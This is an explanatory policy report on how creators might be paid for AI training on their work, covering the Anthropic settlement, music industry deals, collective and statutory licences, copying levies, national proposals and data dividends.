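Few authors of traditionally published books will receive the full $3,127. For trade and university press books, the default is an equal split between author and publisher, or about $1,560 each. Two co-authors would get about $780 each. Self-published authors, and those whose rights have returned to them, should receive the full amount. Textbooks have no default split because their contracts vary too much, so each claimant must state the share their contract provides.

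The lawyers defend the equal split as the industry norm. Writer Beware, a watchdog for authors, calls it somewhat arbitrary and says it is based on a common clause about sharing the proceeds of copyright lawsuits. The default means nobody has to read hundreds of thousands of contracts, but it favours whichever side would have received less under the actual contract, unless the other side notices and objects. Bloomsbury, with 14,000 titles, can also afford to check its rights more easily than an author with one. Its half would come to about $21 million at the original estimate of $3,000 a book.

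The process worked less smoothly when claims conflicted. In September, Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) reported that publishers were making incorrect claims on authors' shares, and that some had told the administrator they had selected 100% by mistake. Claimants had 60 days to resolve disagreements through an online portal, where authors could upload a contract or a letter returning the rights. The Authors Guild warned that the portal might list a disputed book as agreed, and that the author would then have to contact the administrator. Books still in dispute missed the first payment. If the owners cannot agree, the special master decides using confidential documents, and nobody can appeal the decision.

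Some publishers have paid people who get nothing from the settlement. Faisal reports that Wizards of the Coast, which owns about 400 listed *Dungeons & Dragons* books outright, is passing its share of about $1.2 million to the writers. Other companies could do the same for authors who wrote for a flat fee, but the settlement does not require it.

### What the owners gave up

The release covers only books on the list and only events before 25 August 2025. The authors' lawyers describe it as limited to claims arising from past torrenting, the file-sharing method that Anthropic used. Alsup described it more broadly as covering past "inputs", including the piracy and any copying of the books up to the point where a model produces an answer. On Alsup's reading, owners probably also gave up the claim that Anthropic infringed their copyright by training on a listed book before that date.

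That argument had some value because Alsup's fair use ruling on training binds only the three lead authors, as the Authors Guild points out. He had certified the class only for piracy, so other members could have asked another judge to decide the training question differently. The settlement paid them for the strong piracy claim, and they gave up the weaker training claim along with it.

Copyright owners kept every claim over what the models produce, including past answers. If Claude reproduced several pages of a novel in 2024, the novel's copyright owner can still sue. Owners can also sue over anything Anthropic has done since 25 August 2025, including new training, although the company would cite Alsup's ruling if it had bought the copies. It is less clear whether they can sue over existing models. If a court decided that a model's parameters contain a copy of a book, the book's copyright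 owner could argue that the release doesn't cover continued sales of the model because they are new conduct. Anthropic would reply that the copying happened during training, which the release covers.

A court might have rejected a broader release. In 2011 a federal judge rejected a settlement over Google's scanning of library books, partly because it would have released claims over future uses. That settlement would in effect have licensed the works of millions of owners who had never agreed to a licence. A class settlement is therefore much better suited to resolving claims over past use than to licensing works for a developer's next model. Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) emphasises that authors can still sue Anthropic over future conduct. The week the first payments went out, another group of authors sued six AI companies,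 including Anthropic, over the same pirate libraries.

Anthropic must also destroy the pirated files and every copy made from them, and certify in writing that it has done so. It has 30 days from the final judgment, or longer if it has to preserve the files for other cases. Anthropic does not have to withdraw any models, which is consistent with its statement that it trained none of its commercial models on the files. American regulators have sometimes required companies to delete models too. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission settled with Everalbum, a photo storage company accused of using customers' pictures for facial recognition without proper consent. Everalbum had to delete the models it had built with those pictures, but its customers received no money from the settlement.

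### Private settlements in music

The three largest record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued the music generators Suno and Udio in June 2024 over the use of their recordings in training. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with both companies the following month. Each agreement settles the claims over past training and licenses future use in one contract, which is possible because each record company signs only for the rights it controls.

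Universal announced that Udio would pay compensation and launch a subscription service trained on licensed music. Customers could create and share songs inside the service but not take them elsewhere, and Udio immediately stopped ordinary downloads from its existing product. Warner's agreement required Suno to develop licensed models and restrict downloads. Suno launched those models in September 2026, when it had promised to retire its older ones. That promise was a stronger remedy than the writers who sued Anthropic obtained, since Anthropic kept all of its models.

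When the companies announced the deals, they did not disclose the settlement amounts or how much was for past training and how much for future use. They also gave no fixed percentage for performers and songwriters. An artist's share may depend on a recording contract signed decades ago, and on whether the record company treats the money as damages or as licence income, which it often shares more generously than income from sales. Singers also have no Works List to search and cannot object to a judge.

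The record companies promised artists some control over future use. Universal said its artists could choose whether to participate. Warner said that artists and songwriters would decide whether new AI-generated music could use their names, likenesses, voices and compositions. Warner's list does not mention the use of sound recordings for training, and record companies usually own the recordings. An artist might therefore be able to stop a model from imitating their voice but not from training on their records. Neither promise gives artists a say over training that had already happened, because the owner of the recordings can release legal claims over it without asking them.

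For a developer, a private deal is quicker than a class settlement but resolves fewer claims. Warner's settlement with Suno could not release claims held by Universal or by an independent musician. Small copyright owners may have to wait for a class action or go without compensation, while companies with large catalogues negotiate for themselves.

### Clearview and payment in shares

Clearview AI sold searches of its scraped photographs, mainly to the police. People in the photographs sued under privacy laws, chiefly a strict Illinois law on biometric data. Clearview could not afford a large cash settlement, so the settlement that a federal judge in Chicago approved in March 2025 gives the class an interest equal to 23% of the company. That interest was worth about $51.75 million at the company's January 2024 valuation of $225 million.

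Class members receive money only if an event such as a sale of the company or a public offering of its shares turns the stake into cash. A court-appointed official may also sell the stake or, until September 2027, instead demand 17% of the company's revenue since the settlement became final. Lawyers' fees come out of the proceeds.

Shares let people get something from a company that a cash judgment would bankrupt, but they also expose those people to the risks of the business. If Clearview's value fell to $50 million, the stake would be worth $11.5 million before fees. If the company failed, its lenders and suppliers would be paid first and the people in the photographs might get nothing. Private shares can also be hard to sell, and their price is uncertain until someone buys them.

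The payment also gives people a financial stake in the business they sued, and that stake becomes more valuable if Clearview sells more searches of their faces. The attorneys general of 22 states and the District of Columbia opposed the deal, partly because it did not restrict what Clearview could do. Clearview's 2022 settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union had barred the company from selling its database to most private businesses but paid nothing to the people in it. Someone who mainly wanted Clearview to stop using their photograph might reasonably prefer the 2022 settlement.

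Payment in shares can also turn out very well. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold in the year after it settled, so if authors had accepted shares in 2025, they would probably have gained far more than $3,127 a book. But authors can use cash to pay rent or to invest in an AI company, and they can't easily pay rent with unlisted shares. Shares are therefore a reasonable last resort when the developer has no money, but otherwise cash is much better.

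### How to judge a settlement

Anyone assessing a new AI settlement can look for these signs:

- How much one work earns after fees, and how much of that reaches the person who made it.
- How many people receive money, counted separately from how many works somebody has claimed.
- Who falls outside the deal, and whether they could afford to sue on their own.
- Which dates and uses the release covers, especially future training, model outputs and the continued sale of existing models.
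- Whether owners had clear notice and enough time to opt out, and a realistic alternative if they did.
- Whether the developer pays cash on fixed dates or the recipients depend on its future success.
- What the developer must delete or stop doing, and whether anyone independent checks.

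## Paying through a collective or statutory licence

Unlike a settlement, which pays owners once for past copying, a licence can keep paying them for as long as a developer uses their work. One contract can also cover thousands of people who would never have sued. Songwriters have licensed their work collectively through collecting societies since the nineteenth century, and several of these societies now offer licences for AI training. These licences mostly cover future training, so anyone who wants to pay for past training has to adapt them.

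### How a collecting society works

A radio station plays hundreds of songs a day, and each may belong to several writers and companies. Gervais and Finlay (2026) explain in *Collective Management* that negotiating with every owner separately could cost far more than the permission is worth. The station would then have to play less music or break the law. A collecting society avoids this by acting for all the owners at once.

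The society's work starts with a mandate, the contract in which a songwriter authorises it to license their songs. Some mandates are exclusive, which means only the society can sell permission. Huss-Ekerhult and Baris (2025), in *Pro-Copyright, Pro-AI*, note that the Copyright Clearance Center (CCC), the main American society for text, uses non-exclusive mandates and sometimes lets owners set the price of each work. Societies also sign agreements with their foreign counterparts, which is how a café in Stockholm gets permission to play Brazilian songs.

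The society then sets a tariff, or price list. A café might pay by floor area and a broadcaster by revenue. Because a society often controls nearly all the music a customer needs, many countries let a court or tribunal review its prices. In the United States, federal judges in New York do this for ASCAP and BMI, the two largest music societies.

Next, the society must find out what its customers used. A streaming service can report every play, but a café usually reports nothing, so the society uses radio and streaming data to estimate what it played. The society then deducts its own costs and, in many countries, a contribution to cultural or social projects. Suppose a streaming service pays €1 million, and the society deducts 12% for costs and 5% for culture, leaving €830,000. A song with one in every ten thousand plays earns €83, and if the writer's contract gives a publisher half, the writer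 receives €41.50. EU law requires societies to pay out within nine months of the end of the financial year in which they collected the money.

A collecting society could run an AI licence in much the same way, but without the usage reports. Because a work's influence on a model is so hard to measure, the society would have to divide the money according to something cruder, such as each work's length or sales.

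### Voluntary, extended and statutory licences

| | Voluntary | Extended | Statutory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose works it covers | Owners who joined a society | Those owners and others with the same kind of work | Every work of the kind named in the law |
| Who can refuse | Any owner, by not joining | Any owner, usually by opting out | No owner |
| Who sets the price | The society and the customer, sometimes with a tribunal | The same | The legislature, a tribunal or an agency |
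| Whether it needs a special law | No | Yes | Yes |

The Nordic countries developed extended licences in the 1960s, originally for broadcasting. Norway's National Library later used one to put about 250,000 older books online for readers in Norway. Under its 2012 agreement, it paid roughly a third of a krone per page per year, so a 300-page book earned about 100 kroner a year, or less than $20. The library was paying for reading, not AI training, but its scheme shows that an extended licence can cover a large stock of existing books.

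Extended licences are fair to non-members only if they know they can opt out. A French law of 2012 let a society license digital editions of out-of-print books unless the author objected within six months of the book being listed in a public database. The EU's Court of Justice rejected the scheme in 2016 because it did not ensure that authors actually heard about it. The EU's 2019 copyright directive now allows extended licences with safeguards, including publicity and a right to opt out at any time. Spain drafted an extended licence for AI training in late 2024 but withdrew it a couple of months later after creators protested.

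Screenrights (2025), an Australian collecting society for film and television, supports an extended licence for AI because it would especially help smaller owners. Screenrights might also collect more money under such a scheme, but its point is a good one, because a documentary maker with three films is unlikely to be able to negotiate a licence with OpenAI.

A statutory licence covers still more owners, but they depend on whoever sets the price. When Congress created the American licence for copies of songs in 1909, it set the price at two cents a copy and left it there until 1978, while consumer prices rose about sevenfold. The Australian law firm Thomson Geer notes that a compulsory licence would stop owners from refusing AI training or negotiating their own terms, though it might benefit those who want to sell but lack bargaining power.

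Creators who signed away their copyright can do better under a collective licence than in a lawsuit. According to Huss-Ekerhult and Baris, authors and publishers usually govern collecting societies for text together, and some societies pay authors directly. But no such society represents forum posters or people who merely appear in photographs.

### The AI licences on offer

GEMA, the German songwriters' society, announced its own AI licence terms in 2024. STIM, its Swedish counterpart, launched what it called the world's first collective AI licence for music in September 2025, as Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* reports. CCC and Britain's Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA) have introduced licences for text. The RSL Collective, a non-profit that started in September 2025, represents websites that publish their terms for AI companies in a machine-readable file.

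| Society | What the licence covers | Price announced at launch | AI developers named at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| STIM | Training on songs, and the music service built on it | An upfront payment and a share of revenue, with no public rate | Songfox, a Swedish start-up |
| CCC | Employees' use of text with AI tools; separately, training AI systems | No public rate | None |
| CLA | Training on works whose publishers opt in | No public rate | None |
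| RSL Collective | Web pages of participating publishers | Each publisher states its own terms | None |
| GEMA | Training on songs, and the music generated | 30% of the service's net income | None |

GEMA's price may be realistic for a company that sells only music, though such a company would also have to pay the owners of the recordings. It could not work for a general chatbot, because if the societies for books, news, images and music each asked for 30%, the developer would owe 120% of its income.

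Some of these products have little to do with training. CCC first added AI rights to its licence for companies whose employees copy articles at work. The Copyright Agency, which represents Australian writers and publishers, extended its business licence in May 2025 to let staff paste news articles into AI tools.

Demand for training licences has been weak. Wolters Kluwer quotes a 2025 EU Council survey that found such licensing by collecting societies "remains rare in the EU". The Australian music society APRA AMCOS complains that no major AI platform has asked it for a licence in four years. Developers have a reason to wait, since courts may decide they don't need a licence. A voluntary licence also leaves them exposed to claims from every owner who has not joined. None of the societies in the table presented its licence as a way to settle claims over earlier training.

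### Whether collective licensing can work at this scale

Sag (2025), in *The False Hope of Content Licensing at Internet Scale*, doubts that anyone could build an ASCAP for language models. ASCAP has data on which songs people play. A collecting society for AI training would have no such data, so Sag expects that it could do no better than divide the money equally among everyone with a claim, including everyone whose social media posts were in the training data. If it collected $500 million and a billion people had a claim, each would be due 50 cents, and ASCAP doesn't send payments of less than $1 by direct deposit or $100 by cheque. Only large owners would be likely to receive anything, and many of them already have their own deals.

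Large copyright owners also have too little text to replace the web as training data. Sag calculates that *The New York Times* would need about 316,000 years to write as much text as Meta used to train Llama 3. The copyright scholar Pamela Samuelson is sceptical of collective licensing too.

Gervais and Finlay draw the opposite conclusion from the same transaction costs. They think collecting societies are most useful in a market with many owners, many users and tiny individual payments. They recommend direct deals for valuable individual works and voluntary collective licences for the rest. CCC, which sells such licences, publishes their paper. Stratton, the former lawyer for publishers, argues that licensing professionally published works is feasible because the number of licences is manageable and developers can afford them.

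These arguments are mostly about different material. Published books are much easier to trace than anonymous forum posts. Even for books, though, a cost like the $34 per claimed title in Anthropic's settlement would be too high if the licence paid $20. Later payments would cost less because the society would already have the owners' details. Developers could still pay for the books, news and music in their training data, even though Sag is probably right that nobody could license the whole web.

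Technology might reduce the cost of bargaining. In *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, Jurcys and Fenwick (2026) propose that AI agents negotiate on behalf of creators and users. They count about 280 licensing deals by April 2026, most of them negotiated by people. Agents could negotiate millions more, though Jurcys and Fenwick warn that the agents might collude over prices. Cheaper negotiation would not make an individual post more valuable to a developer, so many of these deals would still pay almost nothing.

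Another weakness of voluntary schemes, according to Wolters Kluwer, is that small and independent creators often don't know about them or lack the time to join. Without those creators, a society has an incomplete catalogue to license and little bargaining power against a developer that can go directly to the largest publishers.

### Private copying levies

Copyright owners faced a similar problem when tape recorders became common. Nobody could monitor what people copied at home, and few people would have wanted such monitoring. West Germany responded in 1965 by charging the makers of recording equipment and giving the money to collecting societies. Many countries now have such a private copying levy.

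| Country | Charge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | €6.25 for a consumer phone and about €13.19 for a home computer, under agreements from the mid-2010s | Societies for music, text, film and images share the money |
| France | Up to €14 for a smartphone | Raises €200–300 million in a typical recent year, a quarter of it for cultural projects |
| Canada | 29 cents for a blank CD | Annual income fell from about C$38 million in 2004 to under C$3 million in 2016 |
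| United States | 2% of the price of digital audio recorders and 3% of the price of blank media, since 1992 | Raised little, because it missed computers and MP3 players |

The societies don't know what people copied, so they divide this money using sales, broadcasts and surveys, on the reasonable assumption that people mostly copy what is popular. That assumption is weaker for AI, because an obscure chemistry textbook may improve a model more than a bestseller does.

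Legislators can also protect creators' shares. The American law gives two thirds of the money to the recordings fund and one third to songwriters and music publishers. From the recordings fund, it reserves 4% for session musicians and backing singers, then gives 40% of the rest to featured artists and 60% to the owners of the recordings. Because the law sets these shares, a singer with a bad contract still gets paid. A levy on AI companies could similarly reserve a share for staff reporters and illustrators who sold all their rights.

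Canada's levy shrank as people moved from CDs to phones, because the law did not extend it to phones. A levy on chatbot subscriptions could shrink just as quickly if companies made chatbots free and earned money from advertising instead.

European courts have also limited what levies can pay for and who can receive the money. In 2014, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that private copying levies must not cover copies from unlawful sources, since manufacturers and honest customers would otherwise pay for piracy. A similar rule for AI would exclude books that developers took from pirate libraries, whose rightsholders have the strongest legal claims. In 2016, after the writer Martin Vogel sued the collecting society VG Wort, Germany's highest civil court ruled that the society could not automatically give publishers a fixed share of money the law intended for authors.

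Despite these problems, levies answer part of Sag's objection, because they have for decades paid creators for uses that nobody can track. They work more like a tax than a normal licence, but that isn't a reason to reject them if the aim is rough compensation.

### The three-step test

The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, lets a country allow people to copy foreign works without the owner's permission only if the copying passes a three-step test. The copying must be limited to "certain special cases", must not conflict with a normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably prejudice the author's legitimate interests. A voluntary licence avoids the test because the owners have agreed to it. Supporters of extended licences often argue that these avoid it too, since owners can opt out. A statutory licence has to pass all three steps.

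The test's first step is a problem for any licence that covers almost everything ever published. In 2000, a World Trade Organization panel applied a version of the test to an American law that let many businesses play broadcast music for free. The law failed, partly because it covered most of the country's bars and restaurants. But Wolters Kluwer notes that exceptions for private copying also cover huge numbers of works and have survived. The outcome depends on how precisely the law defines the permitted use, so a licence for "training a general-purpose model" would have a better chance than one for "any use by an AI company".

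A licence limited to training has a better chance of passing the second step than one that also lets a chatbot give customers long passages from a book. One book earns so little as part of a vast data set that copying it for training may not interfere with its normal market, but supplying long passages is a much greater threat to sales. However, a training-only licence doesn't protect a developer whose model has memorised some of the books.

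Fair payment and a right to opt out would help satisfy the third step of the test. A statutory licence provides the payment but, by definition, does not let owners opt out. Wolters Kluwer concludes that a licence narrow enough to pass the test would probably give developers too little legal certainty, while one broad enough to be useful would probably fail.

The first half of that conclusion seems too pessimistic. Anthropic paid for a release that leaves out its models' outputs, so developers evidently see some value in limited protection. The consequences of failing the test can also be mild. The United States never repealed its exemption for bars and paid about $3.3 million to compensate European music creators for three years. The treaty also lets each country decide how to treat its own authors' works, but a licence for domestic works alone would be of little use to companies that train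 on text from everywhere.

### Covering models that already exist

A licence normally permits what the buyer does after signing it. To cover earlier training, the developer could pay an extra fee for the copying it has already done. It would also want a release from the owners' claims, because paying a society does not automatically end them. But a society can give up only the claims its members have authorised it to give up, and a mandate a novelist signed in 1995 is unlikely to mention AI.

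Works with several owners are even harder to clear. In *Davis v. Blige* (2007), an American appeals court held that one co-owner of a song could not eliminate another's existing infringement claim by granting a retroactive licence. Under the same reasoning, a society could not clear past uses of a co-written book with only one author's permission.

Legislators can settle claims for everyone at once, and Congress did something close to this for music streaming in 2018. Streaming services had been playing songs without finding and paying all the songwriters. The Music Modernization Act created a blanket licence for future streaming. It also protected services from most damages in new lawsuits over past use, provided they handed over the royalties they owed. In 2021, twenty services paid the Mechanical Licensing Collective, the society that runs the licence, about $424 million for songs whose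 owners they had not identified.

This is probably the best precedent for a retroactive AI licence, but the streaming services already had a legal price for each song and records of what people had played, while AI developers have no agreed price and often poor records. Owners may also object to losing their claims. Eight Mile Style, a publisher of Eminem's early songs, argued in a suit against Spotify that the act unconstitutionally took its property. A judge ruled for Spotify in 2024 on other grounds, so that argument remains undecided.

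If courts decided that training had been lawful, developers would have their own constitutional objection to paying for it. In 1998, the US Supreme Court ruled that a law could not constitutionally require Eastern Enterprises, which had left the coal business in 1965, to pay for retired miners' health care. Developers could cite that case, though a small charge for recent training would be much easier to defend than a large one reaching back decades.

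A charge on continued use avoids most of these difficulties. The developer would pay for each year it kept selling a model, and could stop paying by withdrawing it. But existing copyright law would support such a charge only if storing or running the model counts as using the copyrighted works. A Munich court found in November 2025 that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics. The same month, a London court held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy because it did not store the pictures it was trained on.

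Legislators could avoid that dispute by making payment a condition of selling AI services in their country, wherever the developer trained the model. This charge would be more like a levy than a copyright licence. It would also not cover models that developers had already retired, even those that had made a lot of money.

### Proposals in Europe, India and Australia

On 10 March 2026, the European Parliament adopted a resolution asking the European Commission to support voluntary collective licences for each creative sector. Parliament also wanted courts to presume that developers who failed to disclose their training data had infringed copyright. It asked the Commission to consider payment for past uses, but rejected a single global licence in return for a flat fee. An economic study for the Parliament had favoured a statutory licence with a modest royalty, PYMNTS reported. The resolution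 doesn't bind the Commission, which has the power to propose EU legislation. The Commission's scheduled review of the copyright directive could not begin before June 2026.

In December 2025, an Indian government committee proposed a more ambitious scheme, a mandatory licence that would let developers train on any work they had lawfully obtained. Copyright owners could not refuse. Developers would pay a percentage of their revenue once they started selling a product. A government-appointed committee would set the rate, and one central organisation would collect the money. The proposal is explicitly retroactive, so companies already earning money from models trained on copyrighted works would also owe royalties.

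The Indian proposal answers a common objection to statutory licences, that they charge developers before anyone knows whether a model will make money. But it could easily fail the three-step test because it covers so many works and doesn't let owners opt out. Nasscom, which represents India's technology industry, dissented and asked for an exception that would let developers use works for free unless the owners opted out.

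The most heated dispute is in Australia. In October 2025, the Attorney-General's Department ruled out a free exception for text and data mining and said it would examine a paid collective licence. According to the technology industry group AIIA (2025), a consultation paper then set out three options, which were to keep voluntary licences, create a compulsory statutory licence or create an extended licence. In July 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that artists must control both the use and the price of their work, and that "anything less, is theft".

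Reports in September suggested that ministers were considering a quite different approach. A letter to Albanese from the News/Media Alliance (2026) and other groups describes a safe harbour, or legal protection, for developers that paid into a fund or signed a set number of deals with rightsholders. AdNews' *Copyright move unlikely in Office of AI announcement* (2026) reports that Anthropic was already said to be offering a pool of money if Australia created a simple system for overall deals.

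The News/Media Alliance objects that such a scheme would let developers take works without permission and would destroy the market for voluntary licences. The Digital Creators Coalition (2026) adds that creators would receive a tiny fraction of what their work is worth. The Alliance's objection is convincing for a large publisher, which can negotiate for itself and would lose bargaining power, but less so for a poet who has never had an offer. A quota of deals would do little for the poet, though, because a developer could meet it by signing with the biggest companies.

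*AI copyright carve-out would be a massive own goal for Australia* (The Point, 2026) reports that APRA AMCOS launched a campaign called "Not theirs to take" in November, with support from the Australian Society of Authors and *The Guardian*. On 24 November, a parliamentary committee recommended making it "easier and fairer" for creators to get paid by companies that train language models in Australia, with strong penalties for companies that don't comply. *AI is learning from creators' work* (Bansal, 2026) points out that the committee did not explain how payment would work. The government expects to publish draft legislation in early 2027.

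The committee's recommendation would do little about past training, because it concerns training in Australia and the leading American companies have done most of theirs elsewhere. A safe harbour might cover existing models, depending on its wording. Four days before the committee reported, the law firm Shine Lawyers began investigating a possible class action against developers including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Bansal observes that the two approaches conflict, since a payment scheme allows training if developers pay, while the lawsuit would argue that training should never have happened without consent. If Parliament passes a safe harbour that covers earlier training, Shine's clients may have few claims left.

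## Paying everyone through a data dividend or levy

Collecting societies pay people who own works, which leaves out forum posters and people who appear in photographs. A data dividend would pay everyone who lives in the place that adopts it, including them, novelists and translators. Nobody would have to trace a work, find its owner or read a contract. But each person would receive little, even from a large sum, because the government would divide it among the whole population.

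### Data as labour

In *Who Owns the Future?* (2013), the computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued that internet companies should pay people for the data they produce. He and the economist Glen Weyl later helped turn this idea into an economic theory. *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues, 2018) argues that companies treat data as capital, a by-product they are free to collect, when they should treat it at least partly as labour. Weyl and the legal scholar Eric Posner made the case at greater length in their book *Radical Markets* (2018).

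Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues blame the low price of data partly on monopsony, a market with so few buyers that each can hold down what it pays. They cite an experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money, which found that an employer could cut pay by 10% and lose well under 10% of the work. They estimate that active users of a Microsoft scheme that rewards web searches with loyalty points respond even less to changes in the reward. This fits the monopsony explanation, but most people search to find something and would probably do it without points. Paying them would then move money to users without producing much more data.

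Treating data as labour mainly supports paying for future data, because payment might lead people to supply more of it and take more care over it. Payment cannot improve a forum post from 2012, so the only remaining argument for paying for past data is that contributors are owed a fair share. Labour is also an odd basis for an equal dividend, because wages normally depend on what a person did. On that basis, someone who answered 10,000 questions on a forum should earn far more than someone who only read the answers.

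### Data unions

One user has almost no bargaining power, since a model hardly changes without their data. Weyl told The Japan Times (2019) that people can't get reasonable pay while so many others hand over their data for free. A data union would bargain for all its members at once. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues imagine one that controls a platform's access to its members' data, so it could enforce a strike by closing that access. It could also vouch for the data's quality. Brookings' *Should we treat data as labor?*, a summary by the same researchers, raises the idea of a minimum data wage, which might stop people from undercutting each other. A Dutch group called Datavakbond ("data labour union") had formed by 2019.

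A strike can withhold only new data. A developer that already holds ten years of posts can keep using them, so a union's bargaining power over past data depends on how much the developer wants next year's posts. People whose photographs came from an abandoned website have no new data to withhold. A programming forum might do better, because people keep asking about new software, and it could make payment for the old answers a condition of access to the new ones.

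Developers might also have a financial reason to accept such a deal. The computer scientist Nicholas Vincent imagines an American developer that is about to lose $5 billion in contracts to a cheaper rival trained on its model's answers. New rules on data would stop the rival but cost the developer $2 billion in retroactive payments and $1 billion for next year's data, leaving it $2 billion better off than without the rules. The example works only if the rules bind the rival, which may be in another country. Vincent acknowledges that the developer would prefer rules that protected its own model's answers and let it keep everyone else's data for free.

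### Newsom's proposal

Governor Gavin Newsom proposed a different version in his first State of the State address in February 2019. He told Californians that "your data has value and it belongs to you" and asked his staff to design a data dividend, according to Fox Business' *Google, Facebook may face 'data dividend' in California*. KQED's *Gov. Gavin Newsom Wants Users to Profit From Online Data* noted that he did not indicate whether he meant a tax on technology companies, a refund to their customers or something else. California has not adopted a data dividend, and by 2026 Newsom was arguing for public ownership of shares in AI companies instead.

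### How much each person would get

Suppose AI companies earn $100 billion a year in a country of 340 million people, roughly the population of the United States. A levy of 1% of revenue raises $1 billion, which gives each person about $2.94 a year. The general formula is

d = r × R / N

where r is the rate, R is the companies' revenue and N is the number of recipients.

| Levy | Total raised | Each of 340 million people | Each of 500,000 authors |
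|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of $100 billion | $1 billion | $2.94 | $2,000 |
| 10% of $100 billion | $10 billion | $29.41 | $20,000 |
| 10% of $1 trillion | $100 billion | $294 | $200,000 |
| 10% of $3.4 trillion | $340 billion | $1,000 | $680,000 |

Paying everyone $1,000 would cost $340 billion. A levy on revenue of $100 billion would have to be 340% to raise that much, which no company could pay. A 1% levy would require revenue of $34 trillion, roughly the annual output of the American economy. A 10% levy would require $3.4 trillion, about 42 times Anthropic's revenue at the end of October 2026.

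The same $1 billion would give half a million authors $2,000 each every year. That is more than the roughly $1,560 that a typical author will receive, once, for a book from the Anthropic settlement. A modest levy can therefore make a real difference to authors, but if it were shared among everyone, each person would get only about enough for a coffee.

People in many countries wrote the text that American companies trained on. If people are paid because their data was used, a dividend for Americans alone is hard to defend. Dividing $1 billion among the world's 8 billion people would give each person about 12 cents.

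A government could also invest the money. If it put $1 billion a year into a fund that earned 5% after inflation, the fund would hold about $33 billion after 20 years. Paying out 5% of that each year would give 340 million people $4.86 each, and the payments could continue after the levy ended. But nobody would receive anything for 20 years, and some of the people whose posts trained the first models would have died by then.

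### What to charge

A levy needs a tax base, the quantity that the government measures and charges for. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) compares several and finds that companies could avoid most of them. The table lists the paper's main candidates and adds two more, revenue and shares.

| Tax base | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Simpler to establish than profit | Takes a larger share of profit from companies with low margins |
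| Profit | Falls on companies that are making money | A company with many businesses has to separate its AI profit from the rest |
| Tokens sold to customers | Rises with use | Misses training, and encourages customers to build their own models |
| Purchases of computing | Covers both training and use | A large company can build its own data centres |
| Electricity used by data centres | Utilities already measure it | Hard to separate AI from other computing, and companies can move |
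| Human-made items in training data | Closest to a claim about data | Hard to check |
| Shares in the company | Includes investors' expectations of future profit | The value can collapse |

Faivre and Cen advise matching a tax's base to its purpose. A tax meant to change behaviour should fall on that behaviour, while one meant to share gains can fall on profits. A data dividend is meant to do some of both. To make companies pay for data, the government could charge them for each training item that a person made. Developers would then pay as much for a spam comment as for a short story, and would have a reason to use machine-made text instead. A charge on profit avoids these problems but would not depend on the data a company used.

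Tax credits can cause similar trouble. Faivre and Cen suggest reducing the tax for companies that pay creators directly, but they warn that a credit based on the amount paid favours a few large licensing deals, whereas one based on the number of people paid favours many small payments.

Legislators would also have to define an AI company. Faivre and Cen ask whether a firm that adapts someone else's model counts as a developer, and whether running a search engine counts as AI if the searches later become training data. One of their answers is to let the government tax any company that advertises its product as AI. This is easy to administer, though a company could avoid the tax by no longer calling its product AI.

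Companies may pass a levy on by raising prices. If American customers paid the whole $1 billion through higher subscription prices, the public would be funding its own dividend, and the heaviest users of AI would be paying people who rarely use it. Legislators could also spend the revenue on something else unless the law reserves it for the dividend. In the United States, though, a tax could be easier to pass than a new licensing law, because Congress has a procedure for passing tax bills with a simple majority, while most other major bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes.

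### How the rule for sharing changes who gains

An equal dividend is the simplest rule, but much of the early discussion assumed that people would earn more if their data had improved a model more. In *Mapping the Potential and Pitfalls of "Data Dividends"*, Vincent, Li and colleagues (2019) simulated such payments for past data. They used influence functions on ten data sets, including loan records, medical records and product reviews, to estimate how much each item had helped or harmed a model's predictions. They then tried several ways of converting those estimates into payments.

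Harmful items make this difficult. Suppose four people's items score 1, 0, −1 and −100. One rule adds 100 to every score and divides the money in proportion to the results, 101, 100, 99 and 0, so the first three people get about a third each. Another rule counts negative scores as zero, which gives everything to the first person. A third ignores the minus signs, on the theory that a harmful item can help engineers find a fault, and gives 98% to the person whose item did the most harm.

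Vincent and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone gets the same and 100 when one person gets everything. The index for US incomes was 39.1. When each person had supplied one item, the first rule produced nearly equal payments. The other two produced much less equal payments, with some Gini values around 80.

Product reviews were harder to pay for fairly because a few people write a large share of them, so even a flat rate per review produced very unequal payments. Adding up each reviewer's scores before applying the first rule lowered the index to 1.6 or less, since a prolific reviewer's scores for helpful and harmful reviews can cancel out.

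Some rules also favoured one group over another. In a data set on adults' incomes, the rule that ignored minus signs gave the median man 2.5 times as much as the median woman. In a German credit data set, it gave people under 40 one and a half times as much as older people. These gaps came from the numbers used to describe people, not from how hard they had worked.

The simulations used small models that sort things into categories, so they can't predict what a chatbot company would pay. The influence estimates were also poor for the one neural network tested, correlating at only 0.24 with the measured effects. Vincent and colleagues point out that unequal payments could reduce overall inequality if the largest went to poor people. Still, the rule with the fairest results barely differed from paying the same amount for every item. When each person has supplied one item, a government might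 as well pay everyone equally and save the cost of measuring influence.

### What Alaska's oil dividend shows

Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil wealth since 1982. A 1976 amendment to the state constitution requires at least a quarter of the state's oil royalties and similar income to go into the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests it in shares, bonds and property. The legislature cannot spend the principal. Since 2018 it has drawn roughly 5% of the fund's average value each year, and it divides that money between dividends and public services. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025.

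Alaska originally planned to pay people $50 for every year they had lived there since 1959. In *Zobel v. Williams* (1982), the US Supreme Court struck the plan down, holding that a state may not distribute benefits to reward residents for past contributions. A US state that paid long-standing residents more because they had produced more data could face the same objection.

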